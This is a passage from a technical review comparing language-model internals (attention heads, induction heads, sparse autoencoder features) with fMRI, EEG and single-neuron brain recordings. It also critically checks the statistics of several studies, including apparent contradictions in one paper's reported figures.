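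Kauf and colleagues (2024) tested how much word meaning and syntactic structure each contribute to the match between GPT2-XL and the brain. They kept the brain recordings from the Pereira sentences but changed the text they gave the model by scrambling the word order, deleting function words such as "the" and "of", or deleting content words. Deleting content words lowered the brain score much more than either of the other changes. They concluded that the match comes mainly from word meaning rather than syntactic structure.

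*Linking artificial and human neural representations of language* (2019) trained BERT further on various tasks and tracked how well brain images could be matched to its sentence vectors as training progressed. Training on ordinary language tasks did not improve the match. Training on scrambled text did, even though it left less grammatical information in the vectors, as measured by a structural probe.

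Both results depend on the recordings, and Hadidi and colleagues judged the Pereira data poorly suited to separating grammar from word meaning. A model's vectors may also keep some of the structure that scrambling was meant to destroy, because a good language model can probably work out who ate what from "bone dog the ate the". Merlin and Toneva's scrambled-text comparison suggested that word meaning is not the whole explanation.

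### Why grammar may leave a small trace in fMRI

A regression explains differences between responses. If all the sentences in an experiment are grammatical and similarly complex, parsing adds a similar amount to every response, so the regression can attribute little variance to grammar even if parsing accounts for much of the brain's activity. Topics, however, vary a great deal from passage to passage. Grammar's share of the explained variance therefore depends on the choice of sentences as much as on the brain. The sentences about the dog in the park were better for detecting grammatical processing because they differed in how listeners were likely to parse them.

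Averaging within a voxel can hide grammar as well. Imagine two equally large groups of neurons in one voxel. The first fires 12 times per second for plural subjects and 8 for singular ones, and the second does the reverse. Each neuron distinguishes singular from plural, but their total firing is the same in both cases, so the voxel shows no difference. Averaging can also obscure topics, but fMRI maps show that neurons with related preferences for meaning cluster together enough for differences to remain detectable. It is uncertain whether neurons with related grammatical preferences do the same. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroscience of Syntax*, every part of the language network is sensitive to both sentence structure and word meaning, even in recordings from inside the skull.

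The Pereira data also have only one value per sentence, so they can't show people revising their interpretation of a sentence within a few words, as listeners in the study of BERT's parse depths appeared to do.

Some grammatical information is also hard to separate from word meaning. For example, "dog" is more likely than "bone" to be the subject of "ate". When researchers count only what grammar adds beyond word meaning, they attribute all of this shared information to meaning.

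These reasons explain why a small share is compatible with a large role, but they are not evidence that the role is large. That evidence would have to come from recordings in which the signals of individual neurons remain separate.

### Grammar in single neurons

Two studies published in June 2026 provide such recordings, and they seem to disagree.

Cai and colleagues, in *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, published in *Nature*, recorded from eight epilepsy patients during ordinary conversation. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscience breakthrough uses AI to uncover the cellular building blocks*, reports that the patients produced 1,895 sentences and that the researchers followed 579 neurons in the frontal and temporal lobes. Automatic parsers labelled each word with its part of speech, its grammatical relation to other words and its depth in the phrase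 structure. The researchers then tested whether the neurons' firing before a word was related to these labels.

| What the neurons tracked | Approximate share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 9% |
| Depth in the phrase structure | 16% |
| Dependency relation, such as subject or object | 10% |
| Both grammar and meaning | 2% |

Few neurons combined grammar with meaning, although their regions handle both. The study also compared single neurons with the local field potential, which pools the activity of thousands of cells around the electrode. The pooled signal was less selective, and a neuron's grammatical preference often differed from that of the signal at its site. Sares suggests in *Using Large Language Models to Map Grammar in the Brain* that this scattering may explain why researchers have struggled to locate grammar by averaging over regions.

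Cai and colleagues also used a language model to represent words in context. These vectors predicted the neurons' firing, with up to five preceding words contributing, but the prediction failed when the researchers swapped in other sentences or meaningless words. The grammatical results, however, rest on labels from parsers, so they show that some neurons track categories that probes also find in models, not that neurons and models encode them in the same way. Depth is also hard to separate from word position, because English sentences tend to get deeper from left to right and a neuron that tracks position will partly track depth. The patients were also speaking, and NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026) stresses that the firing came just before each word, when a speaker is choosing what to say. A model reading text is closer to a listener,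 who has to work out the structure from the words.

In the eLife preprint *Modality-Specific and Amodal Language Processing by Single Neurons*, Lakretz, Friedmann and colleagues (2026) studied comprehension by recording more than 1,000 neurons in 21 epilepsy patients, who read and heard 152 sentences of two to five words. One reason they give for recording single cells is that a very small fraction of units in artificial networks can carry grammatical information. They cite the 2019 paper on number units, of which Lakretz was also the first author. Many of the sentences formed minimal pairs, which differ in a single grammatical property, such as number ("He smiles" and "They smile") or gender ("He smiles" and "She smiles").

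Lakretz and colleagues predicted each neuron's firing from more than 90 features of the text, then removed features to see which mattered. Some cells were highly selective for the form of words. One in the left fusiform gyrus, an area involved in reading, responded to the letter "w", but only in the middle or at the end of a word. Cells in the middle temporal and inferior frontal areas responded to both speech and text, and one of these fired slightly more for questions than for statements. But no cell in the data was selective for a particular value of a grammatical feature, such as plural. The researchers suggest that the brain may spread grammar over many neurons, each of which helps represent several features, much as transformers do.

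The absence of number cells is weak evidence against them. If they were as rare in the brain as in the 2019 network, about 1 in 650, a random sample of 1,000 neurons would contain none with probability

(1 − 1/650)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.21.

The real chance of missing them was probably higher, because doctors had placed most of the fine wires in the medial temporal lobe, which is better known for memory than for grammar. If 200 of the neurons were in the right areas, the chance of missing them would be about 0.73.

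The analysis was not well suited to finding them either. The eLife editors judged the evidence for the paper's main claims "currently incomplete", citing a lack of figures for how many neurons encode each feature and of rigorous tests of whether a cell responds to speech and text in the same way. One reviewer complained that the paper presents a few hand-picked cells and does not report the results of the minimal pairs. The most direct test for number cells is therefore still missing. Another reviewer noted that with so many neurons and features, and no apparent correction for the number of tests, some cells would look selective by chance. This mainly casts doubt on the positive findings about letters and sounds.

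The two studies also set different standards. Cai and colleagues counted neurons whose firing was related to a grammatical label, while Lakretz and colleagues looked for strong selectivity for one feature. A neuron that fires somewhat more before nouns would count in the first study but might not in the second. Both results could therefore be right, since many neurons may carry a little grammatical information while few or none are devoted to a single value.

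In their reply to the reviewers, Lakretz and colleagues promise to count the selective neurons in each region and to correct for multiple tests. They also plan to compare responses to the sound "s" when it marks a plural, when it marks a verb's agreement with its subject, and when it is just part of a word such as "pass". A cell that responded only to the plural would be responding to number rather than sound. The researchers would still have to show, as with the network's units, that the cell keeps this information until the verb arrives.

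## Do individual attention heads correspond to brain regions?

Kumar and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of single heads with brain regions and found no one-to-one mapping. They found a gradient instead, in which some regions match heads that draw on nearby words and others match heads that draw on words from several sentences earlier. The gradient is fairly strong, but it may have more to do with how slowly a head's output changes than with what the head does.

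### What a head adds to a word

The outputs of attention heads are a sharper tool than a layer's full vector, because they leave out what earlier layers added and researchers can examine them one head at a time. For word i, a head's output is

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight on word j and vⱼ is its value vector, the 64 numbers that the head extracts from that word. Whatever a word's vector contains about other words came through a head. The separation from earlier layers isn't perfect, because a head in layer 8 reads vectors that already contain context from the first seven.

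Take "hatch the secret plan" again, with value vectors of only two numbers. Suppose that a direct-object head updating "plan" puts a weight of 0.7 on "hatch" and 0.1 on each of the four words' remaining three, including "plan" itself. If the values are (4, 0) for "hatch", (0, 0) for "the", (0, 2) for "secret" and (1, 1) for "plan", the output is

z = 0.7 × (4, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 2) + 0.1 × (1, 1) = (2.9, 0.3).

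If "abandon" replaces "hatch" and has the value (−4, 0), the weights stay the same but the output becomes (−2.7, 0.3). Its length only falls from 2.9 to 2.7, but it points in nearly the opposite direction. The weights and the length reflect the grammatical relation, while the full output also reflects which verb it is. So even if a head specialises in grammar, its output can match brain activity because of word meaning.

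Parra calculated brain scores for individual attention heads in many models and found that the attention weights were only marginally relevant, while the heads' outputs did better. The analysis pooled voxels from all the language regions, so it can't show which heads match which region.

### 144 heads and 63 listeners

Kumar and colleagues used fMRI recordings of 63 people listening to stories. They gave BERT the transcript, with about 30 seconds of preceding text as context, and averaged each head's output over the three or four words in every 1.5-second scan. Each of the 144 heads outputs 64 values, which gave 9,216 features per scan. For each brain parcel, they fitted one ridge regression to all of these features plus word rate, speech sounds and silences, then tested it on continuous stretches of story held out from the fitting.

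Together, the head outputs predicted activity in the language regions about as well as BERT's full vectors did. In most regions, they predicted it better than both GloVe and labels for parts of speech and grammatical relations. By the researchers' measure, brain scores also differed about twice as much between neighbouring layers with the head outputs as with the full vectors.

The analysis of single heads then took three steps:

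1. Average each parcel's regression weights over listeners and stories, for 192 parcels in the language regions.
2. Measure the importance of each head to a parcel as the length of its 64 weights, √(w₁² + … + w₆₄²). Each parcel now has a profile of 144 numbers.
3. Apply principal component analysis, which looks for the few patterns that account for most of the differences between profiles.

Two components accounted for 92% of the variance, and nine for 95%. This counts against a one-to-one mapping, because if each of ten regions relied on its own set of heads, describing the differences between them would take about nine components of similar size.

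Kumar and colleagues then looked for properties of the heads that varied along these components. One was look-back distance, the average distance to earlier words, weighted by attention. In the example above, "hatch" is three words before "plan", so the distance is 0.7 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.4 words. In a quarter of BERT's heads, the look-back distance was over 30 tokens on average.

Look-back distance correlated with the second component at r = 0.65, accounting for about 42% of the variation between heads along that component. Prefrontal and left anterior temporal parcels were at the long-distance end. Posterior temporal parcels gave more weight to heads that draw on recent words. In GPT-2, look-back distance correlated with the first component, at r = 0.77.

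A head's layer mattered less. Layer correlated most strongly with the ninth component, at 0.45, and that component can account for only about half a percent of the variance.

### What shuffling the heads rules out

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the pattern depended on real heads by shuffling the regression weights among the heads of each layer and repeating the analysis. The table illustrates the shuffle for two heads with two weights each.

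| | Weights of head A | Weights of head B | Importance of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel 1 | (3, 4) | (0, 1) | 5 and 1 |
| Parcel 2 | (0, 1) | (3, 4) | 1 and 5 |
| Parcel 1, shuffled | (3, 0) | (4, 1) | 3 and 4.1 |
| Parcel 2, shuffled | (0, 3) | (1, 4) | 3 and 4.1 |

In a simple example, parcel 1 relies on head A and parcel 2 on head B before the shuffle, and the two parcels have identical profiles afterwards. In the real data, shuffling reduced the first two components' share of the variance from 92% to 17%, and the highest correlation with look-back distance from 0.65 to 0.26. An arbitrary grouping of BERT's features would therefore probably not have produced the gradient.

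But shuffling destroys everything that the 64 features of a head have in common, including properties that have little to do with language. The most worrying of these is how slowly the features change. BERT received about five tokens per scan, so a head that averages evenly over the last 50 tokens shares 90% of its input with the previous scan, while a head that averages over the last five shares none. If activity in prefrontal areas also changes slowly, a regression will favour long-distance heads there, whatever those heads do with the words. The study's supplement shows that head outputs do change more slowly than BERT's full vectors.

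There is good independent evidence that brain regions differ in how much context they use. *Model-based analysis of brain activity reveals the hierarchy of language* (2021), which did not use attention heads, found a progression from sounds and words to sentences and paragraphs in 305 people who listened to stories. The gradient in Kumar and colleagues' data fits this well, but it is unclear whether the heads contribute anything beyond a range of time scales. One could test this by building artificial heads that average random word vectors over the same distances as the real ones. If these produced the same gradient, the gradient would not depend on which words the real heads attend to.

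The analysis also doesn't test what any head does in BERT. A head can get large weights in the regression without affecting the model's predictions. In *Encoding Brain Regions with Sentiment-Relevant Circuits in LLMs*, Sagimbayeva and Dong (2025) instead selected heads that causally affect how a model processes sentiment, and found that removing them weakened the model's match with language regions.

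### Heads that carry grammatical relations

Earlier work had found BERT heads that specialise in particular grammatical relations, and Kumar and colleagues tested whether such heads correspond to particular brain regions. For each head, they trained a classifier to tell from its 64 numbers whether the words presented during a scan included, say, a direct object. They also measured how well the head alone predicted each region, by keeping its weights from the full regression and dropping the other heads' weights. Then they correlated the two scores across the 144 heads for each pairing of 12 grammatical relations with ten regions.

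| Region | Relations for which the two scores correlated in BERT |
|---|---|
| Angular gyrus, middle frontal gyrus | many |
| Posterior temporal lobe | direct object, object of a preposition, clausal complement |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | clausal complement only |
| Medial prefrontal areas | virtually none |

A clausal complement is a clause that completes a verb, as in "He says *that you like to swim*". The heads did predict activity in the medial prefrontal areas, but heads with more grammatical information were no better at it, so the match there probably comes from meaning or the wider story.

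The weak result for the inferior frontal gyrus is surprising, because this region includes Broca's area, which many researchers associate with grammar. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the stories may have been too simple grammatically, that the parcels may not have matched the region's boundaries well, or that the region may matter more for speaking than for listening. Using GPT-2 instead generally produced higher correlations, particularly in the inferior frontal gyrus, but smaller differences between regions.

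It's doubtful that these correlations reflect specific grammatical relations. One head, the first in layer 3, was the best of all 144 at detecting determiners (such as "the"), subjects and verb particles (such as "down" in "shut down"). Some heads may simply carry more information about the words in a scan, which would help them detect many relations and predict brain activity. The specialisation was also modest in these stories. The best head for direct objects was 69% accurate, compared with 60% for the average head and 50% for guessing. Linking a region to direct objects in particular would require showing that the correlation remains after controlling for each head's accuracy on the other relations.

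The correlations disappeared when the researchers shuffled features between heads before fitting the regression, and also when they used an untrained BERT. The correlations therefore depend on what BERT learned and how it divides this among its heads. But neither control addresses the problem of generally informative heads, because both probably make the heads carry more similar amounts of information, which would leave little variation to correlate.

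### Queries and the auditory cortex

Attention involves other quantities besides each head's output. *The Mind's Transformer* (Chen and Sivakumar, 2026) compared how well 13 intermediate results from inside each layer of 21 models predict brain activity. For 74% of voxels in the auditory cortex, the best predictor was the heads' query vectors after rotary position embedding (RoPE), a step that rotates each query by an angle that depends on the word's position. Queries without this rotation were best for only 8%. Chen and Sivakumar regard this as the first neurobiological validation of RoPE.

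A head computes its query before it gathers anything from other words, so the result doesn't show that the auditory cortex combines words as a head does. RoPE also adds information about position, which might help a regression fit slow drifts in the recording or the rhythm of the speech.

The paper also reports that over 90% of voxels in language regions are better explained by something other than the usual full vector. This is weak evidence against the full vector, because if all 13 candidates were equally good and noise decided the winner, any one of them would lose in 12 of 13 voxels, or 92%. The 74% for rotated queries is much harder to attribute to chance.

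### Induction heads and free recall

Interpretability researchers know more about how induction heads work than about most other heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains them with the sequence ABCAB, in which a model should predict C next. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds information about B to the vector of C, because B came just before it.
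2. At the second B, the induction head looks for a token that B preceded. It finds C, copies it and so raises the probability that the model assigns to C.

There is also causal evidence that models use these heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) recounts that the first evidence came from small models with one to three layers and no feed-forward blocks. Removing induction heads made these models worse at using earlier text to predict later text. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on artificial sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

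*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares induction heads with the way people remember lists. In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling the fifth word, they are likely to recall a word from nearby in the list, and more likely the sixth than the fourth. Psychologists describe this with a curve that shows how likely the next word recalled is to come from each distance, or lag, ahead of or behind the last one.

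Ji-An and colleagues obtained a comparable curve for a head by giving GPT-2 a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. They averaged the head's attention scores, from which the model computes its attention weights, by the lag between the current token's first occurrence and the token the head attended to. The curves for induction heads had the same general shape as those for people, with higher scores for tokens near the first occurrence and for those after it.

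They also fitted each head's curve with the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model, an established theory of human recall. In CMR, every word is stored together with a slowly changing context c, which the next word updates:

cᵢ = ρ cᵢ₋₁ + β × (context associated with word i).

ρ is set to keep the length of c at 1. If β = 0.7 and successive words have unrelated contexts, ρ is about 0.71, and the last four words contribute to the context with strengths of 0.70, 0.50, 0.36 and 0.25, starting with the most recent. Recalling a word brings back the context in which the person studied it. That context resembles the contexts of neighbouring words, so those words tend to come to mind next. With β = 1, CMR recalls the list in perfect order.

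Across 12 models, CMR fitted the 20 strongest induction heads better than a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. Its average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for the curve. The fitted β values were in a similar range to those from human studies. Ji-An and colleagues also showed that CMR's equations can be rearranged into a two-layer circuit that resembles one type of induction head.

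Part of the similarity follows from the definition of an induction head, which attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. That token is at a lag of +1, so the head's attention curve has to peak there. The gradual decline in attention at other lags, which human recall also shows, is more informative. CMR is also flexible enough to fit some heads that peak at a lag of zero and are not induction heads. Removing the most CMR-like heads made most of the models worse at using context, but Ji-An and colleagues caution that other properties of these heads might be responsible.

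These comparisons are with human behaviour and a theory of memory, not with neural recordings. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus, a memory structure deep in the temporal lobe, could implement CMR. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a related argument by Whittington and colleagues, who showed that a model of the hippocampus and a neighbouring area is mathematically equivalent to self-attention. The paper leaves open whether this abstract equivalence means that transformers and brain tissue work in similar ways, and an equivalence between two models does not show that either is right about the brain.

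Pinier and colleagues compared single attention heads with the EEG of people completing patterns such as AAABAAA. Of the 20 most brain-like heads in Llama-3.1-70B, seven favoured repeated symbols and nine favoured a symbol that occurred only once. Across 17 models, heads that favoured repeated symbols were slightly more common among the 20 most brain-like heads (23%) than among all heads (18%), but heads that favoured a symbol occurring only once were not. A head that favours repeated symbols isn't necessarily an induction head, which has to find the symbol that came after an earlier occurrence of the current symbol. The EEG signal was also an average over 17 electrodes at the front of the scalp, so it can't link a head to a brain region.

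A direct test could record people with ECoG while they hear a story in which some passages occur twice. Suppose a repeated passage contains the word B followed by the word C. At the second B, an induction head's output contains information about C before C is repeated. If the brain does something similar, its activity should also contain information about C at the second B, and more than at the first. Comparing the two hearings would remove the problem that Schönmann and colleagues found in studies of prediction, because B and C are related in the same way both times. Words are easier to predict the second time, so the regression would need to include surprisal. Induction heads would then have to predict the activity better than other heads with the same look-back distance.

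## Do sparse autoencoder features explain brain responses?

The 64 numbers that an attention head outputs have no individual meaning, so a match between a head and a brain region doesn't show which information produced it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide smaller units, called features, that people can label. In fMRI data, a short list of SAE features can predict a voxel's response about as well as a model's ordinary vectors, and the list roughly describes what the voxel responds to. The features that predict best are broad. The evidence for a detailed map from kinds of meaning to brain regions is much weaker.

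### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a model's vector x into a long list of feature activations f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from them:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c), x̂ = W₂f + b.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b and c are learned offsets, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, use a common form of the training loss:

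loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second penalises the sum of the activations. Suppose the vector is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the vector perfectly with activations of 3 and 4 on the first two features, which add up to 7, or with an activation of 5 on the third alone. The loss is lower when it uses only the third feature. In the SAEs that Guo and colleagues trained on GPT2-XL, about 50 of 16,384 features are active at a time.

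The same pressure can break up broad features when the dictionary is large. A feature for animals may split into separate features for dogs, cats and horses, or it may stop responding to dogs once dogs have a feature of their own. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, counteracts this by rebuilding the vector several times, each time with a larger part of the dictionary. For the one that Lepori and colleagues used, the loss has the form

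loss = ‖x − x̂₁₂₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₅₁₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₈₁₉₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃₂₇₆₈‖² + sparsity term,

where x̂₁₂₈ uses only the first 128 features, x̂₅₁₂ the first 512, and so on. The first 128 have to give a passable reconstruction of any text without help, so they come to represent general properties. Feature number 20,000 appears only in the last reconstruction and can afford to be narrow.

### Predicting a voxel from about 18 features

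Lepori and colleagues took their features from layer 12 of gemma-2-2b, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. Eight people listened to 200 varied sentences in a 7-tesla scanner, which has a stronger magnet than the usual 3-tesla machines. All the sentences had the same number of words, so sentence length in words could not produce a match. For each voxel, the analysis went as follows:

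1. Set aside a fifth of the sentences for testing.
2. In the remaining sentences, keep the 8,000 SAE features most strongly related to the voxel's responses.
3. Use a LASSO regression to pick a few of these.
4. Add the sentence's surprisal, fit a ridge regression and test it on the sentences set aside.

LASSO minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + α(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

A LASSO penalty, unlike a ridge penalty, can set weights to exactly zero. In the earlier example with people and rare words, a ridge penalty of 1 gave weights of 2 and 1. A LASSO penalty of α = 6 gives 2 and 0, which drops the rare words.

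On average, LASSO kept 18 Matryoshka features per voxel. These predicted brain responses about as well as numbers selected in the same way from gemma's ordinary vectors, and better than features from a JumpReLU SAE, a standard design without nesting. Results for layer 14 were similar. LASSO picked a similarly small set of numbers from the ordinary vectors, so the small set of SAE features is not evidence that the brain's code is sparse in the way an SAE is. With 160 training sentences, no method could estimate thousands of weights reliably. The advantage of the SAE is that people can tell what the selected features respond to.

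To check these readings, Lepori and colleagues began with voxels whose response patterns they already knew. Earlier work with the same sentences had found two patterns that accounted for much of the variation in responses. Some voxels respond more to sentences that are hard to process and others to easy ones, and some respond more to abstract content and others to concrete content. They chose 20 voxels of each type per person. For voxels that track processing difficulty, surprisal was enough to account for the responses. Voxels that favor abstract content responded more when a feature for emotions was active (144 of 160) and less when a feature for scenery was active (156 of 160).

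A feature for people and events lowered the predicted response of abstract voxels but did not reliably predict the response of concrete ones. An analysis that places each voxel on a single scale from abstract to concrete would not reveal this asymmetry.

These descriptions are more reliable for a group of voxels than for a single one. Lepori and colleagues split the sentences into halves and selected features separately in each. Of the 15 most common features in each half, 11 were the same. For individual abstract voxels, an average of only 24% of the features chosen in either half were chosen in both. Two lists of 18 features with that overlap would share about seven. This is far more than expected by chance from 32,768 features, but more than half of a voxel's list would change with a different set of sentences.

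### Voxels that respond to people

In a more ambitious test, Lepori and colleagues selected 20 voxels from each person that responded reliably to the sentences but fitted neither of the two known patterns. Most remained unexplained, since even the best features reached a normalised score of only about 0.1.

The one exception was a cluster of 32 voxels that shared ten features, mostly to do with people: relationships and emotions, people performing actions, and pronouns. The researchers found it by taking the features that predicted one voxel, along with the sign of each weight, and testing whether they also predicted other voxels.

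They then searched 1,490 more voxels for the same profile, without using location. The ten features predicted 275 of these voxels well. The table covers the five people who had more than three such voxels, and divides those voxels by whether at least seven of the ten weights had the expected sign.

| Well-predicted voxels | Inside the theory-of-mind area |
|---|---|
| Same profile | 143 of 178 (80.3%) |
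| Different profile | 20 of 86 (23.3%) |

This area is the left temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. It becomes active when people reason about what others believe or want, an ability called theory of mind. The analysis could have identified any area in the left hemisphere, but it identified one that other experiments had linked to thinking about people, which is a success for the SAE features.

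The result is less certain than the voxel count suggests. Neighbouring voxels have similar responses, so 178 voxels from five people amount to far fewer than 178 independent observations. The search also used the same people and sentences as the original cluster. Lepori and colleagues took the area's boundaries from a map based on other people, rather than having these participants do a theory-of-mind task. They add that the three people without a clear profile may differ from the rest, or their data may have been too noisy to show one. Testing the voxels already identified with new sentences about people would settle much of this.

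### Where surprisal is enough

Lepori and colleagues found that SAE features improved predictions substantially over surprisal alone in the temporal areas of the language network. In the network's middle frontal gyrus, neither SAE features nor Gemma's ordinary vectors gave a significant improvement. Noisier recordings are unlikely to explain this difference, because the voxels selected in the middle frontal gyrus were nearly as reliable as those in the temporal lobe.

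An analysis of eight participants could have missed a small benefit in the middle frontal gyrus. But this region also gained least from the additional features, and the anterior temporal lobe gained most, in two 3-tesla datasets. In one, five people read 1,000 sentences; in the other, people listened to nine stories, with whole stories held out for testing. Some frontal activity therefore seems to depend more on how hard a sentence is than on what it is about.

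Even some of the useful SAE features may reflect how difficult a sentence is. The two most common ones across the language network were the scenery feature and feature 44, which is most active when the text contains few tokens. All the sentences had the same number of words, so those with more tokens contain more words that Gemma's tokenizer splits into pieces, and these are mostly rare words. The label for feature 44 is accurate, but the brain presumably responds to the rare words rather than to how the tokenizer splits them. Including both word frequency and surprisal in the regression would show how much feature 44 adds.

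The language regions also had much in common. Features chosen for one voxel predicted other voxels in the same region with an average score of 0.51, and voxels in other regions with 0.50. Individuals differed more, with a score of 0.61 within a person and 0.49 between people. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because the researchers chose the first voxel's features using all 200 sentences, including those on which they later tested the second voxel. Voxels in the same person, unlike those in different people, share some noise, such as the effects of head movement, so features that fit the noise in one can also help predict the other. The between-person score of 0.49 is therefore more reliable.

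### Broad features predict best

The Matryoshka design lets researchers test which level of detail in the model matches the brain. The regressions preferentially selected the first 128 features, which make up 0.4% of the dictionary. Lepori and colleagues predicted brain responses better with these 128 features alone than with all of the more than 30,000 others combined.

One possible reason is that narrow features are rarely active in a set of 200 sentences. The researchers counted how often this happened.

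| Position in the dictionary | Features | Active in at least one sentence | Active in at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st group | 128 | 122 | 45 |
| 2nd group | 384 | 342 | 48 |
| 3rd group | 1,536 | 1,186 | 41 |
| 4th group | 6,144 | 3,397 | 51 |
| 5th group | 24,576 | 5,921 | 37 |

Every group contains about 40 to 50 features that are active in at least a quarter of the sentences, so a lack of active features does not explain why the later groups failed.

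The groups' unequal sizes are a bigger problem for comparing their predictions. Even if no feature were related to a voxel's response, the strongest correlation across 160 training sentences would typically be about 0.22 among 122 independent features and about 0.32 among 10,846, the number of active features in the other four groups. LASSO therefore has many more chance correlations to select from in the larger set and may miss real but modest relationships. A fairer comparison would use only the 40 to 50 frequently active features from each group.

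The selection result is harder to explain this way. When all the features are candidates, most chance correlations come from the later groups, so chance should favour narrow features, but the regressions still favoured broad ones. The same happened in the recordings of stories, which have many more data points.

Lepori and colleagues caution that the preference for broad features may come from the scanner rather than the brain, because averaging over a whole voxel would hide narrow preferences that differ between cells. They point out that the result still wasn't inevitable, since a dictionary's broad features could have been irrelevant to the brain. The finding means that the properties that account for most of the variation in Gemma's vectors also help describe voxels. ECoG or single-cell recordings could test whether smaller groups of neurons match the narrower features.

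### A map from kinds of meaning to regions

Guo and colleagues asked which kinds of features account for the match and whether different kinds match different regions. They trained SAEs on every fourth layer of GPT2-XL and Llama-3.1-8B, and used brain recordings from eight people who had listened to 27 stories. They used GPT-4 to sort the features into types, based on the 20 tokens that activated each feature most strongly and a little context. Two graduate students checked a sample of the labels and disagreed with about 14% of them. The table shows how well each type of feature at layer 24 of GPT2-XL predicted the language network's responses to held-out stories.

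| Features | Share of all features | Correlation with brain responses |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.304 |
| Semantic | 41% | 0.285 |
| Syntactic | 22% | 0.127 |
| Related to prediction | 18% | 0.087 |
| Lexical (word forms) | 11% | 0.019 |
| Random, as many as the semantic ones | 41% | 0.198 |

Semantic features alone thus reached 94% of the full score. Random features with the same total variance as the semantic ones scored 0.213. Semantic features uniquely explained 52% of the variance that the full regression explained, and syntactic features uniquely explained 12%. The syntactic features did relatively better in the inferior frontal gyrus than elsewhere.

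These results agree with Kauf and colleagues' conclusion that the match comes mainly from word meaning. But assigning every feature to a single type makes the types look more separate than they are. One feature classed as semantic responds to "believed", "wanted", "thought", "decided" and "agreed". These verbs all describe mental states or decisions, but they can also all introduce another clause ("she believed that he"). The regression attributes everything such a feature predicts to meaning, even if some of it comes from grammar.

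The mix of feature types also changes with depth, which fits the peak in brain scores at middle layers. Semantic features make up 8% of the dictionary at the input, 41% at layer 24 and 22% at layer 44. Lexical features are most common at the input and prediction features near the output.

For the map, Guo and colleagues divided the semantic features into five kinds. They used two brain-mapping studies and a review of 120 others to predict which brain regions each kind would match. They report fixing these predictions before examining the SAE results.

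| Kind of meaning | Predicted regions | Reported correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete things and living beings | posterior temporal, angular gyrus | 0.141, 0.131 |
| Emotions | anterior temporal, dorsomedial prefrontal | 0.128, 0.121 |
| Social and mental life | inferior frontal, anterior temporal | 0.119, 0.122 |
| Space and location | angular gyrus, posterior temporal | 0.135, 0.124 |
| Events | posterior temporal, inferior frontal | none named as significant |

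Across the 25 pairs of meaning and region, the predictions correlated with the observed scores at 0.72. This agreement appears very good, since the predictions are only "yes" or "no", with ten of the 25 marked "yes", and so the rank correlation could not exceed about 0.85. Ratings of single words for concreteness, emotion and social content did much worse, at 0.31, but there were only four such ratings per word, compared with about 6,700 semantic features.

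### Numbers that do not fit together

Several numbers in Guo and colleagues' paper contradict one another. The most serious contradiction is in their test of how much the brain predictions rely on semantic features. They report that replacing these features' activations with averages lowered the squared correlation by 0.14. But the squared correlation for the full set of features was only 0.304² = 0.092, and it cannot fall below zero. The drop would be possible if the paper had switched to an R² based on prediction errors, which can be negative, but it doesn't say so. The drops it reports for Llama in English, Chinese and French are also larger than the full set's squared correlations.

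A second version of the test gives a more believable result. When the researchers removed the semantic features and refitted the regression, the correlation was 0.194. The squared correlation fell by about 0.055, which is still more than half of its original value. The paper calls this procedure activation patching, but the procedure changes the input to the brain regression, not the processing inside GPT2-XL, so it cannot show whether GPT2-XL relies on these features.

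The map has problems too. The paper reports seven significant pairs, six of them predicted, but then lists eight, all of which are among the predictions. The probability of getting six or more out of seven right by chance is 0.007, as the paper states, but for eight out of eight it would be about 0.00004. The mistake may therefore have made the evidence look weaker than it is, but it is impossible to tell which count is correct. Each prediction was also supposed to have support from two of the three sources, but the link between events and the inferior frontal gyrus has only one.

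Other discrepancies are smaller. Shapley values, which divide the explained variance among the types of features, should add up to 0.092, but the reported values add up to 0.083. Two tables give different brain scores for layers 12 and 36.

The study of reading times has a larger problem. Guo and colleagues added 50 components, computed from the semantic features, to a regression that predicted how long people looked at each word. Adding 50 useless predictors would improve the log-likelihood by about 25 on average. The paper reports an improvement of 24.7 for one measure of eye movements as highly significant (p < 0.001). For people who read word by word at their own pace, it reports 38.4, which with 50 predictors would give p ≈ 0.009, not p < 0.001.

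None of this shows that the main findings are wrong. Other studies support the dominance of meaning, but the map does not yet have such support. Someone should recompute it from the code before others build on it.

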